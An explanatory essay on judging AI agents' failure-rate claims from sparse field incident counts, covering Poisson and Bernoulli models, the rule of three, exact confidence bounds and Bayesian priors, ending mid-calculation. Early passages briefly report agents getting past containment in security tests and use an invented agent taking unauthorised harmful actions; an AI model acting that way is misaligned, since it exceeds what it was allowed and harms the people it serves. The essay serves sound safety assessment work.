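# Updating AI failure-rate claims from sparse field incident counts

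## What does a failure-rate claim say?

A failure-rate claim is a statement that a named kind of failure occurs at or below a given rate per unit of use, for a stated version of a system under stated conditions. Engineers have long made such claims about equipment whose failures can kill people, and they check them partly against records of use. The standards IEC 61508 (safety-related electronics) and EN 50129 (railway signalling), both cited in the self-driving car study *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), allow such evidence, sometimes under the name "proven in use". Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that the same discipline applies to AI, with some of its terms reinterpreted.

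Failure-rate claims are hard to check because a good system seldom fails. After months of use, a developer may have records of millions of sessions but only one to three incidents (observed occurrences of the failure that the claim is about). Counts that small depend heavily on luck. How much evidence they provide against the claim depends on how much the system was used and how complete the record is.

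An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a company database. In an invented example, the developer of one such agent claims that it takes a seriously harmful unauthorised action in at most 1 in 1,000,000 sessions. This kind of failure is real. Pan and colleagues list unauthorised actions among the failures that a reliability claim for AI must cover, and they point to security tests in which agents got past their containment and affected real systems.

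### The parts of a claim

Nobody could test the developer's sentence as it stands, because "seriously harmful" needs a boundary that two people reading the same log would draw in the same place. Deleting a customer's records without permission presumably counts as seriously harmful, and sending a meeting invitation that nobody asked for presumably doesn't. It is less clear whether to count a deletion that the agent attempted but a permission check blocked. Pan and colleagues want definitions of failure to cover unacceptable processes as well as bad outcomes, so on their view a blocked attempt may well be a failure, though not necessarily a seriously harmful one. The developer can include blocked attempts or exclude them, provided it states its choice openly and keeps to it.

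The claim also needs a unit for exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred. Here the unit is the session, though Pan and colleagues mention miles, task-hours and tool calls as alternatives. The choice matters because a session may be a single lookup or a day's work. If sessions grow ten times longer and the agent's rate of harmful actions per tool call stays the same, its rate per session rises about tenfold. Sessions in which the agent could not have harmed anything add nothing to exposure.

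A failure count becomes a rate only when it is divided by exposure, such as miles driven. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with disengagements, in which a self-driving test car leaves autonomous mode, on Californian public roads from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo had nearly four times as many disengagements as Zoox (224 against 58), but Zoox had about seven times as many per thousand miles (0.593 against 0.083).

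Such a denominator is usually missing for AI agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) covers 487 records, of which 184 (38%) involve actual harm. That percentage mostly reflects where the records came from, so it can't show how often agents do harm. Actual harm occurred in 179 of the 202 reports of safety failures and of events in live use, but in only 5 of the 285 responsible disclosures and research demonstrations.

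The claimed rate is the highest failure rate that the claim allows, here one in a million. It isn't an estimate of the agent's actual rate, so an agent that fails once in fifty million sessions also satisfies the claim. The confidence level, often 95%, is a separate number that describes the strength of the evidence rather than the agent. With the same data, a developer can claim a lower failure rate only with less confidence. Readers therefore cannot tell from a rate alone how much evidence the developer thinks it has.

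A failure-rate claim also needs to specify the system and its conditions of use. Pan and colleagues ask for results measured on the exact configuration in use. They treat a new prompt, policy, tool or workflow, like a new model, as a change that may invalidate old evidence. The conditions of use include who gives the agent its tasks, what permissions it has and whether anyone is trying to trick it. Reliability engineers use the term "operational profile" for the mix of tasks, users and conditions, and how often each occurs. An agent may well fail less often when it works only for its developer's staff than when strangers give it hostile documents.

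The complete example might read: "The developer is 95% confident that version 3 of the agent, with its current prompt and tools, takes an unauthorised action that causes injury or a loss above $10,000 in at most one session per million when doing office work for business customers." The figures are arbitrary, but the claim is now specific enough to be true or false.

### Never, seldom, and less often than something else

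If the developer had instead said that the agent never takes such an action, one genuine incident would refute the claim, and no amount of incident-free operation could establish it. Claims of this kind can still be useful. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes claims that a system cannot do something, such as reach external databases. Inspecting the mechanism that prevents the action and trying hard to defeat it gives much better evidence for these claims than counting sessions without an incident.

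"At most one in a million" differs from "never" because it allows incidents. If the agent runs for a few million sessions and fails at exactly the claimed rate, we should expect a few incidents. The first reported incident therefore doesn't prove the developer wrong on its own, as it would if the claim were "never". Overturning the claim requires comparing the number of incidents with the number of sessions. A developer can't dismiss every incident on the ground that the claim allows some, because a high enough count would overturn it, and that count can be calculated.

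A developer may prefer to claim that the agent fails less often than something else, such as its previous version or a human assistant. This can be easier to defend when nobody knows what absolute rate would be acceptable, but it also requires data on whatever the agent is compared with, under similar conditions and with the same definition of failure. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that comparative claims often rest on a "no worse than" baseline, with no numerical threshold and no account of how well assured the baseline is.

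Sparse counts weaken the comparison further. Suppose the old version had two incidents in 500,000 sessions and the new version had one in 500,000. The observed rate has halved, but this is negligible evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally safe, each of the three incidents would be equally likely to occur in either version, and the new version would have one or none of them half the time.

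### Two models of the count

To get from a claimed rate to a prediction about counts, one needs a model of how incidents arise. For systems that act on request the usual choice is the Bernoulli model. Each session is a trial that ends in failure with the same probability p, independently of every other session. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, use it for software that responds to separate demands, where p is the unknown probability of failure on the next demand. In n sessions, the chance of exactly k incidents is

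P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

A trial either fails or does not, so a session with two harmful actions in it counts once.

Systems that run continuously have no natural trials. For these, Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, consider continuous-time models more appropriate. The simplest is the Poisson model, in which incidents occur independently of one another at a constant average rate per hour or mile. If μ is that rate multiplied by the exposure, then

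P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!.

For rare failures, it hardly matters whether we use the Bernoulli or the Poisson model. In the Bernoulli model, the chance of no incident is (1 − p)^n. When p is tiny, 1 − p is almost exactly e^(−p), so this chance is almost exactly e^(−np), the Poisson answer with μ = np. For a million sessions with a failure probability of one in a million each, the chance is 0.36787926 in the Bernoulli model and 0.36787944 in the Poisson model. Le Cam's theorem implies that the two models' probabilities for any statement about the count differ by at most n × p², which is one in a million here. So it does little harm that *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) uses "failure rate" for both a Poisson rate and a Bernoulli probability per mile.

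Both models make two assumptions that can lead to errors. They assume that incidents are independent, so that one incident makes the next neither more nor less likely, and that the rate is constant. The constant-rate assumption is a little less restrictive than it looks. Le Cam's theorem also covers trials with different probabilities, so some sessions may be far more likely to fail than others, as long as each is still unlikely to fail and the average over the mix stays constant.

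Salako and Zhao write that independence is typically justified by demands being rare and the system and its surroundings effectively resetting between them. An agent comes fairly close to this if it starts each session with an empty memory, but not if it carries notes from one session to the next. Even without memory, a single attack aimed at many sessions could produce a cluster of incidents. The failure rate may also shift when the model or its users change. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* calls the Bernoulli model an acceptable approximation in many practical scenarios, which seems fair. Salako and Zhao caution that any such model is a postulate, and nobody can be completely certain that it holds in practice.

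### The expected count

Under either model, the most useful single number is the expected count, the claimed rate multiplied by the exposure. This is the average number of incidents if the true rate equals the claimed rate. For the agent, with a claimed rate of one in a million, the Poisson formula gives these figures.

| Sessions | Expected count | Chance of no incident | Chance of exactly one | Chance of two or more |
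|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 90.5% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 26.4% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 5.0% | 14.9% | 80.1% |

An expected count of 0.1 means that ten such agents, each running 100,000 sessions at exactly the claimed rate, would have about one incident in total. The table assumes the highest failure rate the claim allows, so an agent with a lower rate is more likely to have no incidents than the table shows.

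The same number of incidents therefore means different things in different rows. If the claim were true, two incidents in 100,000 sessions would have a probability of about one in two hundred, while two in three million would be fewer than expected. In the top row, a record with no incidents is also almost no evidence for the claim, because an agent failing at the highest rate the claim allows would produce such a record nine times out of ten.

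### Confidence in a rate and the probability of a rate

Salako and Zhao compare two meanings of the claim "We are 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million." In the frequentist sense, the 95% describes the method of testing. If the true rate were above the bound, the system would have at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests. The rate is a fixed unknown number, and the method assigns no probability to it.

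In the Bayesian sense, the 95% is the probability that the failure rate lies below the bound, given a prior and the field data. The prior is the assessor's probability distribution over the failure rate before seeing the data. The assessor updates it by Bayes' theorem as data come in.

A toy case shows how much a frequentist statement can differ from the probability an assessor should give a claim. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is either 0.1 or 3 per million sessions, and a million sessions pass without incident. An agent with the higher rate would achieve this only 5% of the time, and a frequentist can report that figure regardless of anyone's prior beliefs. An assessor who began with even odds between the two rates should now put about 95% on the lower one. A sceptic who began by giving the lower rate only 10% should now give it 67%. Both have the same record and the same frequentist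 statement, but the sceptic should still give a probability of about one third to a rate three times the claimed rate.

Somebody deciding whether to keep the agent running presumably wants the Bayesian number, because they need to know how likely this agent is to be dangerous. Calculating that number requires a prior. Salako and Muhammad mention extensive successful operation in other settings, detailed analysis of parts of the code, and the quality of the development process as evidence that can justify one. There may be little such evidence for a new kind of AI agent. Frequentist bounds are the natural place to start because they don't need a prior, although they answer a slightly different question.

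### Three verdicts

The upper and lower confidence bounds are the highest and lowest failure rates that the data do not rule out at a stated error level. If the error level is 5% for each bound, the upper bound is the failure rate that would give a 5% chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer, and the lower bound is the rate that would give a 5% chance of seeing that number or more.

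A claim is supported if the upper bound is at or below the claimed rate, because every rate that the data haven't ruled out then satisfies the claim. It is rejected if the lower bound is above the claimed rate. Otherwise it is neither supported nor rejected, which will be true of many claims when data are sparse. For example, one incident in a million sessions gives a lower bound of about 0.05 per million and an upper bound of about 4.7 per million. If the developer claims a rate of one per million, the true rate could be twenty times lower or nearly five times higher.

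Before there are any field data, every claim is neither supported nor rejected by them. Developers often defend a claim by citing the lack of evidence that the agent exceeds its claimed rate, which gives the claim little support because the same is true of an agent that nobody has ever used. The verdict also depends on the error level. Stricter levels widen the gap between the bounds, so both support and rejection take more field data.

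### Where the claim sits in a safety case

Even full support for the failure-rate claim would not show that the agent is safe enough to use. Showing that requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Lee and colleagues describe the usual structure as claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. Here the overall claim is that the agent is acceptably safe for office work, and the failure-rate claim is normally one of several that support it. Field incident counts are one kind of evidence for the failure-rate claim, as are test results and expert judgement. At most a tenth of the studies Lee and colleagues reviewed tied their claims to monitoring after deployment.

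The safety case also has to argue that the claimed rate is low enough, which no incident count can settle. Pan and colleagues offer a simple measure of risk, the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. The volume of use also matters, because an agent that runs ten million sessions a day at exactly its claimed rate will cause about ten seriously harmful incidents a day.

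## What does a record with no incidents show?

When a record contains no incidents, the lower confidence bound is zero, so the record can't reject any claimed rate. It can still support a claimed rate, and the lowest rate it can support depends only on the amount of exposure and the confidence level.

### The rule of three

Let p be the agent's unknown probability of failure per session, and suppose n sessions have passed without an incident. Under the Bernoulli model the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%. To find it, set

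(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and take natural logarithms of both sides:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −2.996.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 2.996/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The three comes from the choice of 95% confidence. For 90% confidence the factor is −ln(0.10), or about 2.3, and for 99% it is −ln(0.01), or about 4.6. The approximation is close even in small samples; with 20 trials it gives 15%, and the exact value is 14%.

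At 95% confidence, three million clean sessions give an upper bound of 0.9986 failures per million, which just supports the developer's claim of one per million. The minimum needed to support it is 2,995,731 clean sessions. At 99% confidence, the same record gives a bound of about 1.5 per million, and the agent would need about 4.6 million clean sessions to support the claim.

Even an agent with half the claimed failure rate has only a 22% chance of completing three million sessions without an incident, and an agent with a tenth of the claimed rate has only a 74% chance. A developer who hopes to support a claim with a clean record should therefore claim a rate several times higher than the one it believes the agent has.

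The rule became widely known through a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that had never had a fatality. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) introduced the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. None of the published series in the paper included a major blood-vessel injury that cost a patient a limb or their life. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 4 to 120 per 1,000 operations, because some of the series were tiny.

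AI evaluators now use the same arithmetic. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 harmless responses in a row are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that a model's rate of harmful responses is below 1%. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, plans a few hundred runs per condition for the same reason.

Applying the rule requires knowing n, the number of roughly independent trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audits zero and near-zero results that AI developers have published. One came from repeated runs of a single task, and another counted tasks that the model had attempted up to 30 times each, so neither count can simply be used as n. A "0%" reported without a count or a rounding convention is worse, because it may not mean that there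 were no failures.

### What the bound does not mean

The upper bound is not an estimate of the failure rate. Hanley and Lippman-Hand imagined a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the first 167 patients to receive the new one have none. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk. This doesn't suggest that the new agent is more dangerous, because with only 167 patients the upper bound couldn't be any lower, however safe the agent is. The rate that best fits the data is zero, but that is hardly a sensible estimate either.

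The bound also doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of lying below it, because that claim requires a prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, examine how much the choice of prior matters. Under a uniform prior, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the trials. After n clean trials, the probability that p exceeds x is (1 − x)^(n+1), and setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit of about 3/(n + 1). For the agent, that is about 3 in 3,000,001, practically the same as the earlier bound.

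The frequentist bound can be read as a probability statement under a uniform prior, but that prior is implausible for an office agent. It assigns even odds to the agent doing serious harm in more than half of its sessions, and a probability of one in a million to the developer's claim being true. Other priors that statisticians use to express ignorance give different answers. With the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 1, the limit is about 1.9/n, or 0.64 per million after three million clean sessions. Winkler and colleagues show that priors of the same general shape can make the limit arbitrarily close to zero.

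Informative priors can change the answer far more. Winkler and colleagues suppose that an assessor expects the new contrast agent's risk to equal the old one's on average, and is 95% sure that the new risk is less than five times the old. They fit a standard probability distribution to these two judgements and update it on the 167 incident-free cases. The upper 95% limit drops to 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

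This looks like a large gain from modest assumptions, and it comes partly from the curve. Before any patient has received the new agent, the curve already puts about two thirds of its probability on risks below one in a million, which neither judgement implies. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* warns that a complete prior may contain assumptions nobody has justified, and that conclusions from records with few or no failures are very sensitive to them. Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to avoid this problem.

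An upper bound can also mislead when used in a further calculation. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gives about a 2% chance that she had the disorder, while using their best estimate of that rate gives about 5%. The seemingly cautious choice therefore understated her risk. A developer whose alarm has never gone off falsely could make the same mistake by using the upper bound on its false-alarm rate to dismiss the first real alarm.

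Finally, even a low bound on the incident rate per session allows a high chance of an incident over many sessions. At a rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one incident in the next 700,000 sessions is about one half. The risk over many attempts also depends on whether an attacker can build on partial successes. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider an agent that has to pass four milestones to complete a dangerous task and has failed ten test attempts at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, then under their assumptions the record shows with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in a campaign of 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that claim only for campaigns of up to 10 attempts.

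### Rates too low to test

The exposure needed is about three divided by the claimed rate, so supporting a rate ten times lower takes ten times as much operation without an incident. For a low enough rate, that much operation is impossible before release. Kaur takes 100,000 trials as a feasible ceiling for a benchmark. If our agent completed that many without an incident, its upper bound would be 30 per million, thirty times the claimed rate.

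*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes this limit in aviation. Its example is a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, failures would be ten billion hours apart on average. Testers running one copy would wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli say that budgets rarely allow more than ten. Supporting the claimed failure rate with a record of no failures would take about three times as long.

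They also examine two ways around the problem, one of which is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six fixes. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other way is to have several teams write the program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and joint failures were far more common than independence would predict. Showing that joint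 failures are rare enough takes as much testing as this method was supposed to save. The same objection would apply if our developer added a second model to approve the agent's actions and multiplied the two failure rates, since the second model may make mistakes in the same situations as the agent.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion by a Bayesian route. Starting from a prior that treats all failure rates alike, they show that the probability of surviving a further time t, after a time t₀ without failure, is

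t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives a probability of one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and establishing an even chance of lasting a billion hours takes a billion hours without failure. A strong prior would shorten the test, but the conclusion would then rest almost entirely on that prior. Somebody who wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours after testing for only a thousand must essentially believe before the test that the median is a million hours.

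Littlewood and Strigini doubt that the developer's past successes could justify such a belief. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor began with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes there is still a one in twelve chance that the next product falls short. Their argument allows that engineers could build extremely reliable software, but implies that they would not know they had done so until the software had seen a great deal of use. The arithmetic seems right to me, which leaves room to disagree only about how much confidence other evidence can justify. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that even IEC 61508, the safety standard that allows evidence from use, acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to show by statistical testing.

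### The 275 million miles

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, asked how far such cars would have to drive without killing anyone to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If R is the probability of getting through a mile without a death and C is the confidence required, the number of clean miles is

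n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

Here R is 0.9999999891 and C is 0.95, so n is 2.996 divided by 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

Less severe failures are much easier to test for because they are more common. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the same fleet could show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries, 77 per 100 million miles, by driving 3.9 million miles without one, which would take two months. Doing the same for deaths would take at least 275 million miles. Showing that the cars' death rate is 20% below that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years. Conservative Bayesian inference can replace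 some of this driving with evidence from before the road tests.

### What mass deployment changes

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concludes that it may be impossible to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many are on the road. AI services can accumulate very large exposure quickly. If our agent runs ten million sessions a day, it passes three million in a little over seven hours. A million copies running continuously would accumulate even Butler and Finelli's ten billion hours in about 14 months. Copies of the same software share the same faults, so we can add their exposure together as long as the version and the operational profile stay the same.

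The evidence then comes from use on real people, who bear the risk while it accumulates. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict rare failures from smaller tests. They measure the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, and extrapolate from the highest probabilities to much larger numbers of queries. Their forecasts worked for up to three orders of magnitude more queries. This could help a developer find and fix some rare failures before release, though forecasts for still rarer ones would face Butler and Finelli's objection to extrapolating beyond what anyone has checked.

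Handling more sessions per year doesn't shorten the time needed to support a claim about the total harm a service causes. Suppose the developer claims that the service will cause at most one serious incident a year on average. With N sessions a year, the claimed rate is 1/N per session. Supporting it takes 3N sessions without a serious incident, which is three years of operation regardless of N.

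Mass deployment quickly produces evidence only about failures that somebody notices. A fatal crash seldom goes unnoticed, but an agent could send confidential files to the wrong customer without anyone reporting it. Three million sessions with no reported incident support a claim of at most one incident per million sessions only if nearly every incident would have been reported.

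## How many incidents are enough to reject a claimed rate?

One incident proves that the agent can fail, but not that it fails more often than the developer claims. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) makes the same point about software testing, noting that an estimated failure rate of 0.003 isn't enough to determine how confident we should be that the true rate exceeds 0.001. Three failures in 1,000 runs and 30 in 10,000 both give that estimate, but only the 30 failures are enough to reject a claimed rate of 0.001 at the 5% level.

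### Exact bounds for any count

Under the Poisson model, the confidence bounds after k incidents have an exact formula, given here for a 5% error level on each side:

lower bound = χ²(0.05; 2k) / (2 × exposure)

upper bound = χ²(0.95; 2k + 2) / (2 × exposure).

Here χ²(q; d) is the value that a chi-square variable with d degrees of freedom stays below with probability q. Any spreadsheet can calculate it. For the upper bound after one incident, d is 4 and the value is 9.49, half of which is 4.74. With no incidents, the lower bound is zero by definition.

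Garwood's *Fiducial Limits for the Poisson Distribution* (1936) includes tables of these bounds. The factors below come from a newer table, *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable*. They are chi-square values already divided by two, so dividing them by the exposure gives the bounds.

| Incidents | Lower factor | Upper factor | Bounds after 3 million sessions, per million | Claim of one per million |
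|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 0 to 1.00 | supported |
| 1 | 0.05 | 4.74 | 0.02 to 1.58 | neither |
| 2 | 0.36 | 6.30 | 0.12 to 2.10 | neither |
| 3 | 0.82 | 7.75 | 0.27 to 2.58 | neither |
| 4 | 1.37 | 9.15 | 0.46 to 3.05 | neither |
| 5 | 1.97 | 10.51 | 0.66 to 3.50 | neither |
| 6 | 2.61 | 11.84 | 0.87 to 3.95 | neither |
| 7 | 3.29 | 13.15 | 1.10 to 4.38 | rejected |

Each bound has a 5% error level, so together they form a 90% interval. Many publications instead give 95% intervals, with 2.5% on each side, which makes the factors for one incident 0.03 and 5.57.

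The equivalent under the Bernoulli model is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which replaces the Poisson probabilities with binomial ones. The difference matters only when trials are few. After one failure in 25 trials, the upper bound is 17.6% by Clopper-Pearson and 19.0% by the Poisson formula. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) uses the one-sided version to bound the share of planted attempts that a company's checks catch.

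Statisticians call these intervals exact because their error never exceeds the stated level, whatever the true rate. They are longer than approximate intervals, which hold their level only on average, as Thulin (2013) explains in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*. Cook, in *First time seeing a rare event*, uses the Jeffreys prior and gets a 95% interval of about 0.1/N to 4.7/N after one event in N observations, somewhat narrower than the exact one. Breitung and Maes (2015), in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, prefer Bayesian intervals from a uniform prior because these have the right error level and the shortest length on average. But that average covers all failure rates from 0 to 1, and nearly all of them are irrelevant to this agent. A guarantee at every rate seems worth the extra length when judging a safety claim.

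### Using the lower factors to reject a claim

The lower factors also show when to reject a claimed rate. If the expected count is below the lower factor for k, k incidents are enough to reject the claim, because the claimed rate would produce k or more incidents less than 5% of the time. At a claimed rate of one in a million, the expected count is the number of sessions in millions. Two incidents are enough to reject the developer's claim if they occur within about 0.36 million sessions, three within 0.82 million, and five within 1.97 million.

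At three million sessions the expected count is 3, and rejecting the claimed rate at the 5% level takes seven incidents. An agent failing at exactly that rate would have six or more incidents 8.4% of the time and seven or more 3.4% of the time. The risk of wrongly rejecting the claim is therefore 3.4%, because no whole-number cutoff gives exactly 5%. Garwood warned that the true error may often be considerably smaller than the stated one. At the 1% level, rejection takes nine incidents.

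These thresholds assume that the assessor fixes the exposure in advance and checks the count only once, because repeated checking makes a false rejection more likely.

### Between losing support and rejection

One incident in three million sessions raises the upper bound from 1.00 to 1.58 per million, so the data no longer support the claim. Any count from one to six leaves the claim neither supported nor rejected.

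An agent that fails more often than claimed can still produce a count in this gap. If its true failure rate is twice the claimed rate, it will average six incidents in three million sessions, and it has a 61% chance of having six or fewer, which is too few to reject the claim. Even at three times the claimed rate, that chance is 21%. People who accept the claim until the data reject it will therefore probably keep accepting one that is wrong by a factor of two. With more sessions, the gap narrows relative to the expected count. At ten million sessions, four incidents or fewer support the claim and sixteen or more reject it, and an agent with twice the claimed rate has an 84% chance of reaching sixteen.

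*Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* (Schmidt, Heimel and Cui, 2025) describes how medical researchers also mistake a failure to reject a hypothesis for support for it. In one subgroup of a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban, the estimated rate of severe bleeding was 0.86 times the rate on placebo, with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 1.87. The trial's researchers concluded that the drug caused no increase in such bleeding, though their data were compatible with almost double the risk. Schmidt and colleagues recommend choosing the largest acceptable increase, say a ratio of 1.25, and concluding that the drug is safe enough only if the interval's upper bound is below it. For an AI agent, the claimed failure rate is the equivalent threshold, so incident data support the claim only if the upper bound on the agent's failure rate is below the claimed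 rate.

While the count is in the gap, the decision whether to keep the agent running depends on who bears the burden of proof. Some versions of the precautionary principle place it on whoever wants to carry on a hazardous activity. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* favours the view that these rules are only a means to other goals, such as giving more weight to avoiding certain harms. If that is right, the burden should depend on how bad it would be to wrongly stop the agent or wrongly keep it running.

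For decisions about keeping the agent in use, that is a reason to put the burden of proof on the developer. The developer's customers bear most of the harm if the claim is false, and the developer chose the claimed rate and holds the logs. But a regulator that wants to punish the developer for a false claim should have to reject the claim first. Even an agent with half the claimed failure rate will probably have an incident within three million sessions, so punishing developers whenever a claim loses its support would punish many whose claims are true.

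The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once used a graded version of this burden. Under its *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), guidance for makers of new diabetes drugs, companies compared the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events with the rate in a control group. If the upper bound on the ratio of the two rates was 1.8 or more, the company needed more data before it could apply for approval. Between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug if its benefits justified this, but would generally require a further safety trial. Below 1.3, the company generally didn't need one. The FDA also said that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring, even with an upper bound below 1.8.

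The rule was expensive. The FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), a draft that replaced the earlier guidance, reports that none of the completed trials had found an increased risk of events caused by blocked blood vessels, and that some had found a reduced risk. The FDA's advisers wanted further trials to depend on signs of risk in a drug's own development rather than on one rule for every drug. That objection is fair, but without the trials the FDA would not have known that these drugs were safe in this respect.

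In Europe, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) places the burden of justifying their decisions on AI developers, but only for large-scale "systemic" risks. According to the European Commission, it is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Companies that sign the code go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable, and they explain why in a report. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as a serious incident or near miss, has materially undermined their reasons. A single incident can therefore require a developer to justify its decision again, well before there are enough incidents to reject a claimed rate.

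### When one incident is enough

One incident is enough to reject a claimed rate at the 5% level if the expected count is below 0.0513. For the agent, the incident would have to occur within the first 51,000 sessions, or within the first 10,000 at the 1% level.

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and NASA's management at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that, at management's figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

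If management had been right, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights would have been

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^25 ≈ 0.00025,

or 1 in 4,000. The expected count was about 200 times smaller than it needed to be for one loss to reject the claim. If the engineers were right, the chance was 22%. The Clopper-Pearson bounds after one loss in 25 flights are 0.2% and 17.6%, which rule out management's figure and leave the engineers' figure standing.

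The 24 successful flights before the accident had given little support to management's claim, since they were compatible with a loss rate as high as 12%. A count of losses also leaves out the warnings from those flights. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, and officials treated the survival of those flights as evidence of safety. Feynman replied that the designers had never meant the seals to erode, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

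Even if the Shuttle is a famous example because it failed, one would have to search through thousands of safe programmes before a 1-in-4,000 coincidence became likely. Management's figure was also implausible on other grounds. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, and Feynman thought that even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable for solid-fuel rockets with the technology of the time.

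The objection has more force against a rejection that only just reaches the 5% level. Suppose a thousand different agents each fail in exactly one in a million sessions, as claimed, and each runs for 50,000 sessions. About 49 of them will have an incident, and testing each of those agents on its own will reject a true claim. A journalist who writes only about agents with incidents will see only those 49.

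One incident can be enough if an investigation finds its cause. Ray and Thakkar give the example of an airliner's terrain warning that sounds too late at a certain combination of altitude, descent rate and distance from the ground. Once engineers know the combination, they can check how often aircraft meet it instead of waiting for more failures. Suppose our developer discovers that the agent deletes a customer's records whenever it opens a certain kind of spreadsheet, and that one session in 100,000 involves such a spreadsheet. The agent then fails at least ten times per million sessions, so the claim is false even if the incident count alone isn't enough to reject it. If such spreadsheets turned up only once in fifty million sessions, this fault alone wouldn't make the claim false, though the agent may have others.

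### How much one incident should change a belief

Rejecting a claim at the 5% level doesn't make it 95% likely to be false. How far the incident record should shift someone's belief depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the record under a rival rate divided by its probability under the claimed rate. By Bayes' theorem, the odds in favour of the claimed rate over the rival after seeing the record are the earlier odds divided by this ratio.

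Take one incident in 100,000 sessions and a rival rate of ten per million. The expected count is 0.1 under the claimed rate and 1 under the rival. The Poisson formula gives a likelihood ratio of

(1 × e^(−1)) / (0.1 × e^(−0.1)) = 0.368 / 0.0905 ≈ 4.07.

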